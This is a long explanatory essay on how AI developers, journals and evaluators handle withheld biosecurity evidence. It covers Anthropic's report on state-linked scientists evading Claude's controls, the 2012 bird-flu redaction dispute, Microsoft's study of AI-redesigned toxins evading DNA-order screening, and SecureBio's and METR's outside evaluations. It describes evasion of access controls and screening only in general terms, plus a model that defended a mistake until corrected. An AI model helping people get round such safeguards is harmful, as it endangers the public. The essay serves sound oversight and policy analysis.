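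Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and what it called the specific biological agents and techniques. It did name chikungunya and two groups of viruses, so it presumably meant particular strains, toxins and methods. The missing detail matters most in the orthopoxvirus case, because a reader would judge work on mpox, which caused an outbreak in 2022, very differently from work on smallpox, which no longer circulates.

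### Privacy as a reason for withholding

Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the details was to protect the users, not to keep the details from attackers. It wrote that the users were working scientists, that it did not assert they intended harm, and that identifying them or their laboratories could expose them to harm. Such privacy concerns can justify withholding material that contains no hazardous biology.

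Anthropic did not apply the same rule throughout the report. It published an alleged Russian spy's online alias and the web domains behind a dating scam, and it named the countries involved in all six of its conventional-weapons cases. Anthropic gave the biologists more protection, apparently because it was less sure of their aims. The distinction is fair because a mistaken accusation of weapons work could ruin a career or put someone in danger.

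Deleting names may not be enough to protect the users' identities. Few military laboratories study a given virus in a given way, so a reader who knew the country and the research plan might identify the group. An editor would then have to cut scientific details as well, including those that other biologists need to judge the work. Unlike trial participants, who can agree in advance to let researchers share their transcripts, these users gave no consent, and Anthropic could hardly have asked for it during a covert investigation.

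Privacy arrangements can also leave no record to review later. Under zero data retention, an AI provider agrees not to store a customer's messages. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service of this kind to hide what its users were asking, and those users continued to reach Claude that way after the bans.

### Who saw more than the public

Anthropic reported that it shared its findings on the chikungunya case with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. It did not name the authorities or report whether they agreed with its interpretation.

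Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that two outside experts, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, reviewed the report before its release. Weber is a former US assistant secretary of defense, and Monarez is a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Volz does not mention either of them reading the conversations. Weber described the cases as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, which goes well beyond Anthropic's claim. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Unless Weber saw evidence that Anthropic left out, his statement is an expert's opinion and does not independently confirm the facts.

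### Weapons work or ordinary biology

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thought it impossible to tell what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) lists what Koblentz would want to examine: the scientists' publications, their institutions' affiliations, their funding, and other evidence that the country has an active programme. Outsiders can't start checking most of these without the names and countries that Anthropic withheld. Koblentz also pointed out that armies study infectious diseases to protect their troops, as the US military does.

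Evasion is weaker evidence of weapons work than it first appears. Koblentz acknowledged that secrecy can be a sign of such work, but anyone who uses Claude from a country where Anthropic offers no service has to get around the block. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the same help that American and European scientists get. The request to keep the toxins' identities vague is more suggestive, but the scientist may have wanted to hide unpublished work from rivals or from a foreign company.

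The virologist Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research went further, arguing that many of the experiments, if not all, were basic biology. He made the remarks to *Science*, and Dnews relayed them in a Greek news article, *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. He noted that researchers often study mutations already seen in nature, sometimes in safer stand-ins for the virus. This may not apply to the chikungunya application, which by Anthropic's account proposed to make infectious virus more harmful in live animals. Such work can still have a medical purpose, and an independent virologist could read the proposal and assess it.

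Anthropic had anticipated part of this objection. It accepted that the same research could lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and argued that sophisticated actors exploit this to make their work look innocent. It cited Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. The example shows that innocent-looking work can serve a weapons programme, but such work can't help distinguish weapons scientists from ordinary ones if we would expect it from both.

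Anthropic treated the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers doing significant dual-use work routinely evade its controls, not as evidence of imminent biological threats. Many of the reactions drew broader conclusions. Account records are good evidence of evasion, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic's reading of them. None of the scientists appears to have replied publicly. Anonymity protects them but also prevents them from correcting Anthropic's description without identifying themselves.

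Summaries of Anthropic's report disagree about the orthopoxvirus researcher's aim. Gounder says the researcher was trying to help the viruses evade immune defences, while Dnews says the aim was to find mutations that would make a virus less virulent. Anthropic's account is closer to the Dnews version. According to Anthropic, the application concerned a gene whose deletion weakens the virus, although the same knowledge could serve the opposite purpose. Readers can settle this disagreement by reading Anthropic's report, but only someone with the application can check whether Anthropic summarized it correctly.

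### Selected cases without a comparison

Anthropic said its cases were the most notable and novel it had found, not typical ones. It also reported that a search of 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Gounder noted that the company did not disclose how many of the 35 had worrying uses. Anthropic could publish that number without identifying anyone.

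Even with the number, readers would lack a comparison with biologists elsewhere. If investigators found the same share of worrying projects at American and European universities, the result would be little evidence of a problem specific to adversarial states. Anthropic could test this by giving independent virologists research plans from both groups, with names, countries and institutions removed, and asking which concerned them. The reviewers would need to keep the plans confidential, because the science alone might identify some of the laboratories.

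Anthropic's estimates of how much Claude helped are also hard to verify. It judged the help in the influenza case to be limited and mainly clerical, yet its description includes designing studies and deciding which experiments to prioritize. New graders could reread the thousands of messages and judge whether the help was mainly clerical, but they would still not know what the users could have done without Claude. In the orthopoxvirus case, a virologist with access to a high-containment laboratory could presumably have written the application unaided, so Claude may only have saved time.

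## Restricted publication in journals, from bird flu in 2012 to protein design in 2025

Scientific journals had to decide who could read dangerous research well before AI developers did. In December 2011 the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish two bird flu papers without their methods, and promised to share the methods privately with scientists who needed them. It never set up a way to do this, and the journals published both papers in full in 2012. In October 2025 *Science* published a study of AI-designed proteins under an arrangement much like the one the government had promised. A nonprofit holds the sensitive data and code and gives them to researchers it has vetted.

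### Two bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. In 2011 two teams reported making versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. Until then, scientists had been unsure whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals.

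The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts that advises the US government, reviewed both manuscripts. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the experiments, announced the outcome on 20 December in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the work to do harm. It also asked for a fuller account of the public health benefits and safety precautions. The government agreed and passed the recommendations on, but they were not binding.

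Under this plan, everyone would learn that the virus might one day cause a pandemic, but only people with a good reason would learn how the teams had changed it. According to a summary of the board's reasoning in Asia Research News' *Comment*, one of the altered viruses had remained highly pathogenic, meaning it still caused severe disease. The board saw significant potential for harm in publishing the work in full.

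The main argument against redaction was that the details were useful. A laboratory that monitors wild flu viruses would want to know which mutations to look for, and a redacted paper would probably have left them out. Other virologists also could not have used it to repeat the experiments. *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, a news report from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Philip Campbell, who called the recommendations unprecedented and stressed that full details of flu research were essential for public health. *Science* made its response depend on the government setting out a written, transparent plan to give the missing information to every responsible scientist who asked for it, according to a statement quoted in Zimmer's *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*.

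### The missing access system

In its December statement, NIH said the government was working on a way to give people with a legitimate need secure access to the details. That would have meant deciding who qualified, sharing the details with them and preventing further spread, in many countries and at short notice.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought experts together to discuss the two studies. The experts concluded that redaction was not workable for these papers because nobody could arrange it soon enough, and they preferred full publication after a delay. The researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their findings at the meeting, then revised both manuscripts.

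US export-control laws were a further obstacle. CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* reported that these laws take effect when someone has to withhold information for security reasons. If the journals had printed redacted papers, the laws would have made it impossible to share the missing details. Laboratories in countries where H5N1 circulates were among those with the most use for the details, so a purely American access system would not have reached many of the people it was meant for.

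### The vote of March 2012

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider the revised manuscripts. It questioned the authors, consulted flu and security experts, and received non-public data and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

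| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the papers? | Probably not; the viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air | Yes, in Fouchier's case; his viruses appeared to be both |
| Would the details help public health? | They may improve surveillance, risk assessment and vaccine planning | Probably not soon; wild viruses may evolve differently, and too much attention to these mutations could distract from others |
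| What would redaction do to international cooperation? | Other countries might think the United States was hiding useful information | Cooperation is essential, but Fouchier's data should still stay private |

The members disagreed about whether Fouchier's viruses were as dangerous as they looked, as well as about how to weigh risks and benefits, even though they all had access to the same manuscript, authors and secret briefing. If a journal had relied on an attestation from only one or two of these experts, the answer would have depended heavily on which ones it asked. Once the paper was public, any virologist could examine the question. But if the minority was right, publication had also given attackers what they needed.

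The board's reversal supports openness less than the vote suggests. The board was judging revised manuscripts, and it warned that any further information on how to make a virus both highly pathogenic and airborne should stay out of Fouchier's paper. According to CTV News, one member said the board would have preferred to keep to redaction. By that account, the board backed full publication partly because redaction was not available.

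Both sides of the board agreed that the government still needed a way to give controlled access to sensitive findings, and noted that many of the unsolved problems were legal. They also wanted funders to identify dangerous research early, rather than when a manuscript was ready to print. A US policy released the same week required early reviews of this kind for federally funded work. Michael Osterholm, a board member who directs CIDRAP, complained that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

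*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The blog emptywheel (2012) noted that *Science* devoted the whole issue to H5N1 and made it free to read. Within six months, anyone could read details that the government had wanted to limit to vetted scientists.

### Microsoft's study of DNA-order screening

Companies that make custom DNA use software to check each order for sequences linked to toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023 two Microsoft scientists, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, found that freely available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software missed them. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how they borrowed a practice from computer security, where researchers keep a new software flaw secret until its makers have fixed it.

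The team tested redesigned versions of 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses, and worked with DNA companies and software makers to improve detection. On the Microsoft Research podcast *Ideas* (2025), Wittmann recalled that the major screening platforms had a fix within one or two weeks. Horvitz's Microsoft post *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work on tests and patches, so the quick fix was presumably a first version. In about July 2024, the team told DNA companies worldwide about the flaw. It released a preprint that December, and the *Science* paper followed in October 2025.

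The team did the study entirely on computers, so they had to predict which redesigned proteins would keep their original structure and perhaps their function. A reviewer with access to the private files can therefore see which sequences the software missed, but not how many would have produced a working toxin.

Writing the paper took about a month, according to Wittmann, and deciding what to put in it took another year and a half to two years. Some of the experts who advised the team thought nobody should ever share such information because the consequences could be catastrophic, while others thought nobody could build defences without it. The authors withheld some sensitive details from the manuscript they sent to *Science* and explained why, but the peer reviewers asked for them. The authors then proposed a permanent system for vetting requests, and *Science* accepted it.

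Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, said that the published paper contains much information that was missing from the preprint. Even without that information, the preprint had persuaded some protein designers, who had previously read warnings about AI and biosecurity that contained little data.

### How the access scheme works

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, runs the scheme. Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, explained that the authors asked how much each item would help an attacker who could already set up the open-source tools without help. They published the items that would help little and sorted the rest into three tiers. The last column of the table below shows what an outsider could do with each tier.

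| Restricted material | Possible help to an attacker | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned protein sequences | Perhaps a little | Whether other screening software catches the same sequences |
| The sequences, with a record of which ones the software caught | Quite a bit more | Whether the reported detection rates are right (reanalysis) |
| The code that produces the redesigned sequences | Possibly a lot, because it is ready to use | Whether the result appears again from the beginning (replication) |

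Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use of the data, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Alexanian said most people with a reason for wanting the data should be able to get it if they belong to a recognizable institution or can explain why they do not. The authors focused on defining grounds for refusal. Rejected applicants receive a list of the reasons and can contest them.

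Approved users sign an agreement suited to the material, which includes a promise not to disclose it. Horvitz's post does not specify whether they may publish findings that contradict the study. A good agreement would guarantee that right, because a scientist who recomputed the detection rates and found them wrong could report the corrected rates without revealing any sequences.

The scheme allows restricted material to be declassified once the risk has fallen, for example if better screening software makes the old sequences easy to catch. But the post gives no date for reviewing the restrictions and no test for lifting them, so material could stay private because nobody is responsible for reconsidering it. If IBBIS can't continue, another trusted organization is to take over.

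Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment intended to fund the storage of the material and the handling of requests permanently, on the model of a long-running study of AI at Stanford University. An endowment protects independence better than a yearly grant because Microsoft cannot threaten to stop paying if a user finds a mistake. Still, Microsoft chose and funded the organization that controls access to material from its own study, which outsiders may want to check, and one of IBBIS's senior staff is an author of that study. IBBIS could reduce this conflict by publishing the names of the committee's members and keeping the study's authors out of its decisions.

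Horvitz wrote that, to his knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before. SecureBio already restricted its virology benchmark in a similar way, but no journal had made access a condition of publishing the results.

### Why the protein scheme was ready in time

The Microsoft team had far more time than the NSABB. The NSABB received the bird flu manuscripts after researchers had submitted them to journals, and it reversed its first recommendations about four months after making them. The Microsoft team recognized the hazard at the start and worked on the problem for two years. More time alone would probably not have saved the 2012 plan, because export law would still have blocked sharing the redacted details unless the law changed.

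The 2025 scheme was also easier to run. In 2012 the people who needed the details included flu laboratories across the world, some of them watching for an outbreak. The protein data mainly interest developers of screening software and the researchers who test it. Many of those developers already had the fix when the paper appeared, so a slow answer from IBBIS would not leave them unprotected, whereas no comparable fix existed for a new flu virus.

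Jacob Beal, a co-author who works on screening software, argued that people who could reproduce the experiment within hours were close enough to the problem to be told about it. The restrictions hide very little from them and mostly slow down less skilled people. Toxins are also not contagious, so a leak would do less damage than a leak of the bird flu methods. For both reasons, imperfect restrictions are more acceptable here than they would have been in that case.

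In 2012 the journals, the board and the authors were all waiting for the US government, whereas in 2025 the authors designed the restricted-publication scheme themselves, found a nonprofit to run it and paid for it. This avoided some of the delay but may not have removed the legal problem. Many of the 62 toxins are subject to export controls, and Horvitz does not explain in his post whether American law limits what IBBIS can send abroad. Researchers in this field still have to keep these laws in mind. For example, the abstract of *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, 2026) ends with a notice that it contains no technical data controlled under US export regulations.

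### Requests and outside checks

Microsoft described the scheme in October 2025, just after the paper came out, when it was too early to report how many requests IBBIS had granted or refused. IBBIS could publish those figures without risk, along with the tier requested, the applicant's country and the time each decision took. Readers could then tell whether the scheme approves most applicants or whether few people have tried to use it. Alexanian said she hoped that people who tried and failed to get access would explain why.

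The 2026 abstract describes a consortium that coordinates responses to weaknesses in screening software, including those found by the Microsoft team and by a separate group. The consortium has written data-sharing agreements based on computer-security practice and plans a standing group to connect testers with the makers of screening tools. This should help to fix new flaws quickly, but fixing flaws does not verify the study's published measurements, and the abstract does not describe an independent check of them.

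Many of the people best qualified to check those measurements also helped produce them. Staff of two DNA companies and of RTX BBN, which makes screening software, co-wrote the study. Their participation made the patches possible but left fewer outside experts to review the work. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA companies, wants someone to repeat such a study about every six months because the AI tools used in this one were already two years old. A new team that repeated the study with restricted access to the old sequences could check the original result and measure how well the patches still worked.

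At a 2025 workshop held by the US National Academies, Diggans also called for a shared vocabulary and formal norms on what counts as a significant information hazard. Without them, another team could put similar data in a different tier, and a reviewer would have no standard for judging whether that was a mistake.

### The 2026 proposal on pathogen data

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a policy article in *Science*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) asked governments to limit access to a narrow band of new virology data that biologists use to train AI models to vetted users, and to leave most biological data open. They sorted data into five levels. The lowest has no restrictions, and the strictest controls apply to data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that the concern is with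 specialized biological models, not ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Some developers already leave virus data out of training, but others could add it back if it stays public. According to Newsmax, which quotes the *Science* article at length, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues also want governments to make sure that biosecurity rules do not shut out researchers from poorer institutions or countries, either as contributors or as beneficiaries.

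### Fairness in who gets vetted access

A rule that favors recognizable institutions is convenient for reviewers, who can check a well-known university in minutes, but it disadvantages independent critics and competent laboratories the reviewers have never heard of. IBBIS helps by letting applicants explain a missing affiliation, though the committee still has to decide which explanations to believe. Excluding outsiders can also weaken the checking of the research if everyone who passes the vetting knows and works with the authors.

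Long delays and unexplained refusals have already caused trouble at NIH's committees for access to human genetic data, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the *Science* article. The committees can take months to answer, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at unpopular research. Appeals are difficult or impossible. The companion paper therefore calls for guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal to a neutral body. The IBBIS scheme only partly meets that standard, because rejected applicants learn the reasons but take their complaints back to IBBIS.

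Cost can exclude researchers who would pass vetting. For the two highest levels of pathogen data, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose secure computing systems where approved researchers run their own code on the data and take away only results that someone has checked. This would allow reanalysis without releasing the data, but such systems are expensive to run. The group wants the US Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply, and usage fees would cover part of the running costs. American funding might not help a laboratory in a poorer country, and even modest fees could exclude it.

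Some of the proposed security measures could also burden certain scientists more than others. One would flag a user who logs in from an unexpected country, which could inconvenience scientists who travel or collaborate abroad. Another would identify people by how they type and move a cursor, but it needs months of data on each user. A visiting researcher with a three-month project might finish before the system had enough data to identify them. The operators could check for these effects by comparing false alarms and waiting times between countries.

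*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), has two main principles, fair access and stricter checks for riskier tools. Rogue Scholar's *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic, explains that NTI recommends no checks for some tools and a review of the whole project for others. Letting people use a model on its developer's servers, without downloading it, can open it to more users at less risk. The commentator liked the framework but doubted that universities would adopt it, because promotion committees reward scientists for releasing software openly and give little credit for running a vetted service. Hosting such a service also costs money for years. The Microsoft scheme has an endowment for this, which few academic laboratories could match.

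Fairness matters most during an outbreak, when a laboratory that waits weeks for approval may lose the chance to help. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose lifting restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. A later commentary on Rogue Scholar (2026) agrees that exceptions are necessary and adds that they must not depend on slow deliberation while a deadly virus is spreading. Governments could avoid this delay by agreeing beforehand on what triggers an exception, such as a WHO declaration of an international health emergency. Researchers in the affected country would then get the data at the same time as everyone else, without first needing a foreign committee's approval.

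## Outside evaluators who see unredacted evidence

Under the Microsoft scheme, scientists can apply for access to withheld data. AI developers more often choose an outside organization, show it a model or a document in confidence, and let it publish some account of what it found. For biology, that organization is usually SecureBio or a government institute.

### SecureBio's tests of two OpenAI models

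SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI switched off the filters that block hazardous biology requests, but the model had also learned in training to refuse some of them. SecureBio ran its question sets and computer tasks. Three of its biologists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model.

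The conversations produced evidence that test scores could not. In one, the model received a research aim and a set of samples, and proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study, which it is unlikely to have memorized. In another, it misread a paper and defended its mistake until the biologist pointed it out. SecureBio concluded that the model would probably give novices limited help, because it withheld practical detail, but might help experts plan. SecureBio acknowledged that it had not systematically tested whether the safeguards would stop a determined user.

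The model's refusals made it hard for two of the biologists to find the limits of its knowledge in their own fields. For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version, which has neither filters nor trained refusals. The version prepared for release refused a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, so SecureBio could measure the model's ability on it only with the railfree version. That version achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice.

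SecureBio published its own report on each model and left out most of the hazardous content. When it quoted GPT-5.5's replies, it replaced sensitive words with labels such as "[dual-use objective]". The labels hide the biological details, but readers can still see that the model declined a request and then gave correct answers anyway.

SecureBio also published a result unflattering to OpenAI. OpenAI had described the safeguards for the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 as its most robust yet. After the release, SecureBio tested them with BioTIER, its set of prompts that models should either answer or refuse. The model answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%.

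The two reports differ on GPT-5.5's score on World Class Bio, SecureBio's test of very rare expertise. The April report gives a pre-release version 53.2%, with a margin of only 0.6 points. The summary of the June report puts GPT-5.6 Sol's 68% about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for the older model. Given the small margin in April, chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference. The released model may have been better than the version SecureBio tested, or SecureBio may have changed the settings. A pre-release score may therefore not reflect the performance of the model people eventually use.

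These assessments provide a second set of measurements but do not check OpenAI's own. SecureBio used its own questions and graders, and its reports do not describe any review of OpenAI's private tests. If an OpenAI rubric rewarded the wrong skill, SecureBio's scores might lead a reader to doubt the company's conclusion but could not reveal the flaw in the rubric.

### The AEF-1 standard

SecureBio, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, helped write the forum's AEF-1 standard for independent assessments and has published an explanation of how it applies each part.

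| Part of AEF-1 | SecureBio's commitment | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Asks for near-final models and versions without safeguards; states publicly when access was insufficient | A developer can refuse |
| Conflicts of interest | Discloses funding; accepts none that depends on results; gives developers no control over its work | A developer may still pay for the assessment |
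| Analytic autonomy | Chooses the methods; controls the analysis and wording of its public reports | The developer reads the report first and can ask for redactions |
| Methods and results | Lists the tests, settings, scores, model versions and dates of access | Redactions may remove some of these |
| Sensitive information | Withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property; does not let developers hide poor results | The two sides may disagree about what is confidential |

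Under SecureBio's principles, a developer may point out confidential business information for SecureBio to remove, but has no authority to redact unfavorable findings. This limit matters most for independence. Some facts could be both confidential and unfavorable. For example, the amount of computing power a model needed to pass a test might be a trade secret and also show how easily an attacker could get the same result. The principles do not specify who would decide such a case.

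SecureBio lists publishing its own reports as a practice that goes beyond AEF-1. It does this so that nobody takes its findings out of context, and it promises to publish corrections. A separate report is useful because a developer's account of an evaluation can be short. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives SecureBio's evaluation less than a page. But SecureBio commits to publishing results only "where public disclosure is appropriate", so it could withhold a whole report. It could show readers how often that happens by listing every assessment it completes, including the unpublished ones.

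### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also evaluate models. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten members that includes the European Union. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls outside evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI.

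The institutes publish their biology results selectively. Under the approach in Canada's guidance, which UK AISI calls "selective disclosure," hazardous datasets stay private to prevent misuse and to keep the questions out of training data. CAISI's biological evaluation of GPT-5.5 has its own short section in OpenAI's system card. A government result that appears only in a developer's document is less useful as an outside check, because the developer controls the rest of the document and may control how much space the result gets.

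As Ho and Berg noted, some independent bodies do not name the models they test. RAND wanted to avoid misconceptions about particular models. A government institute may also want to avoid directing attackers to a model with weak safeguards. If it depends on companies for voluntary access, it may not want to embarrass them either.

When an institute publishes a result without naming the model, readers cannot compare it with the developer's own claim. If the institute reports that "Model B" outperformed virologists, for example, readers cannot check whether Model B's developer acknowledged this. The institute could name the model once the developer has fixed the weakness or a set time has passed. The Frontier Model Forum suggests 12 months as a possible limit for keeping specific vulnerabilities private.

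### Anthropic's rules for reviewing redacted reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its released models every three to six months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, promises to keep redactions to a minimum, mark each one and try to give a brief reason. Permitted reasons for redaction include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy.

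As written, Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are generous. Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic says it would not withhold something from them merely because it was sensitive or might leak. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether its stated reasons for redacting are sound and whether any redaction affects a point they disagree with. Reviewers must keep confidential information private but are otherwise free to criticize the report and the company's conduct.

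However, Anthropic has to commission such a review only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a very high bar. Biological ability is not part of that definition, so Anthropic could redact an entire chapter on biological weapons without having to commission an outside review, unless the report also covered a model that crossed the AI research threshold.

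According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has had the power since April 2026 to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. It had not requested one for the August 2026 Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, thought it should do so at least for the next report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* listed three things that would settle the questions raised by the August report. The first was an outside review, and the second was the incident details that Anthropic had redacted.

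An unredacted report can also leave out underlying evidence. In one Risk Report, Anthropic's chapter on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons is seven pages long, too short to include full rubrics or participants' answers. Someone who read the whole chapter could judge the company's reasoning but could not rescore a trial. Under its policy, Anthropic expects to spend some time answering reviewers' follow-up questions but does not commit to giving them the raw records.

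The same limit applies to the risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic redacted text it expected to increase the risk of misuse or reveal too much commercial information. It let technical employees read the redacted passages, promised to share them with some outside reviewers, and asked all reviewers to comment on the redactions. But the report covers alignment, the risk that the model itself acts harmfully. Anthropic described the virus-protocol trial in the separate system card, so a reviewer who read the complete risk report may not have seen any of the trial's 18 critical-failure gates.

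### METR's reviews and SecureBio's pilot

METR has shown that a reviewer can see private material and still disagree in public. Anthropic supplied an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February 2026, and other materials for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in places, and it included a section on the redactions. It also reviewed a revised version that Anthropic provided on 3 March. METR (2026) published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences, and promised another if the final public version changed in a way that affected its opinion.

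METR was more critical of a chapter in the February Risk Report, where Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the chapter did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Readers can compare the two versions to see which criticisms Anthropic answered.

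Biology has had less of this scrutiny. In a June 2026 summary, Anthropic cited METR's testing to support its conclusion that Claude Mythos 5 was well below human engineers at AI research. It cited no outside test there for its biological conclusion, although it considered that judgment much less clear than earlier ones.

SecureBio has begun to fill the gap. It published a pilot review of the Risk Report that preceded August's, and in October 2026 it was reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA. This review would be most useful if SecureBio judged the tests themselves, for example how many of the 18 gates would stop a real attempt. SecureBio could discuss redactions as METR did in its reviews, but METR studied the behaviour of AI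 systems and their use in research, which needs different expertise.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees' access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. That month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord, which included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

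Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. CNA reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted content.

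Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly defined investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can challenge redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

SecureBio, the evaluator with the most relevant expertise in biology, therefore has the least access and the weakest right to publish. Anthropic said it would consider expanding both after the current review. Starting small is reasonable for a new arrangement, but Anthropic's main argument for controlling publication is weaker in biology than elsewhere. CNA reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control because they feared reviewers would leak trade secrets, but a verdict on a virology rubric need not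 reveal anything about how Anthropic trains or runs its models. The verdict might contain an information hazard, but SecureBio already has rules for redacting those.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. None of the four specializes in biosecurity. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements gave them less than employee-level access and so did not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, a claim Mowshowitz found plausible.

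Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model comes too late, because a model can cause harm inside a company long before release. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it has been working towards becoming an embedded evaluator. The argument applies less directly to biology, where the main fear is that outsiders will misuse a model after gaining access to it.

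In biology, the better argument for embedding evaluators is that human trials take time to prepare. An evaluator who is there from the start can read the rubric before anyone takes part, confirm that nobody changes it, and watch the grading. A reviewer who arrives after the trial has to reconstruct all this from the company's records.

### Who chooses the reviewer

Developers choose who reviews them and can favour organizations that are unlikely to cause trouble. Anthropic's policy tries to prevent this by excluding organizations with a financial stake in the company. It also lists teams whose success depends entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar firms as an example of unsuitable reviewers. The Trust must approve the choice. These rules are useful, but the developer still draws up the list of reviewers.

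Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, shows why critics are concerned. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess, and by that standard Accenture looks like a poor choice.

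SecureBio has less of a financial conflict. Its review of 2025 reports a multi-year grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, so it does not depend entirely on AI companies. But it has a different conflict as a reviewer, because it helped develop three of Anthropic's automated biology tests, according to *SecureBio*, a web page that summarizes the Mythos Preview system card. One of the three covers the evasion of DNA screening, and Anthropic has since questioned its own scoring of that skill. Anthropic could ask someone else to review those tests, because its policy allows it to divide a report among several reviewers.

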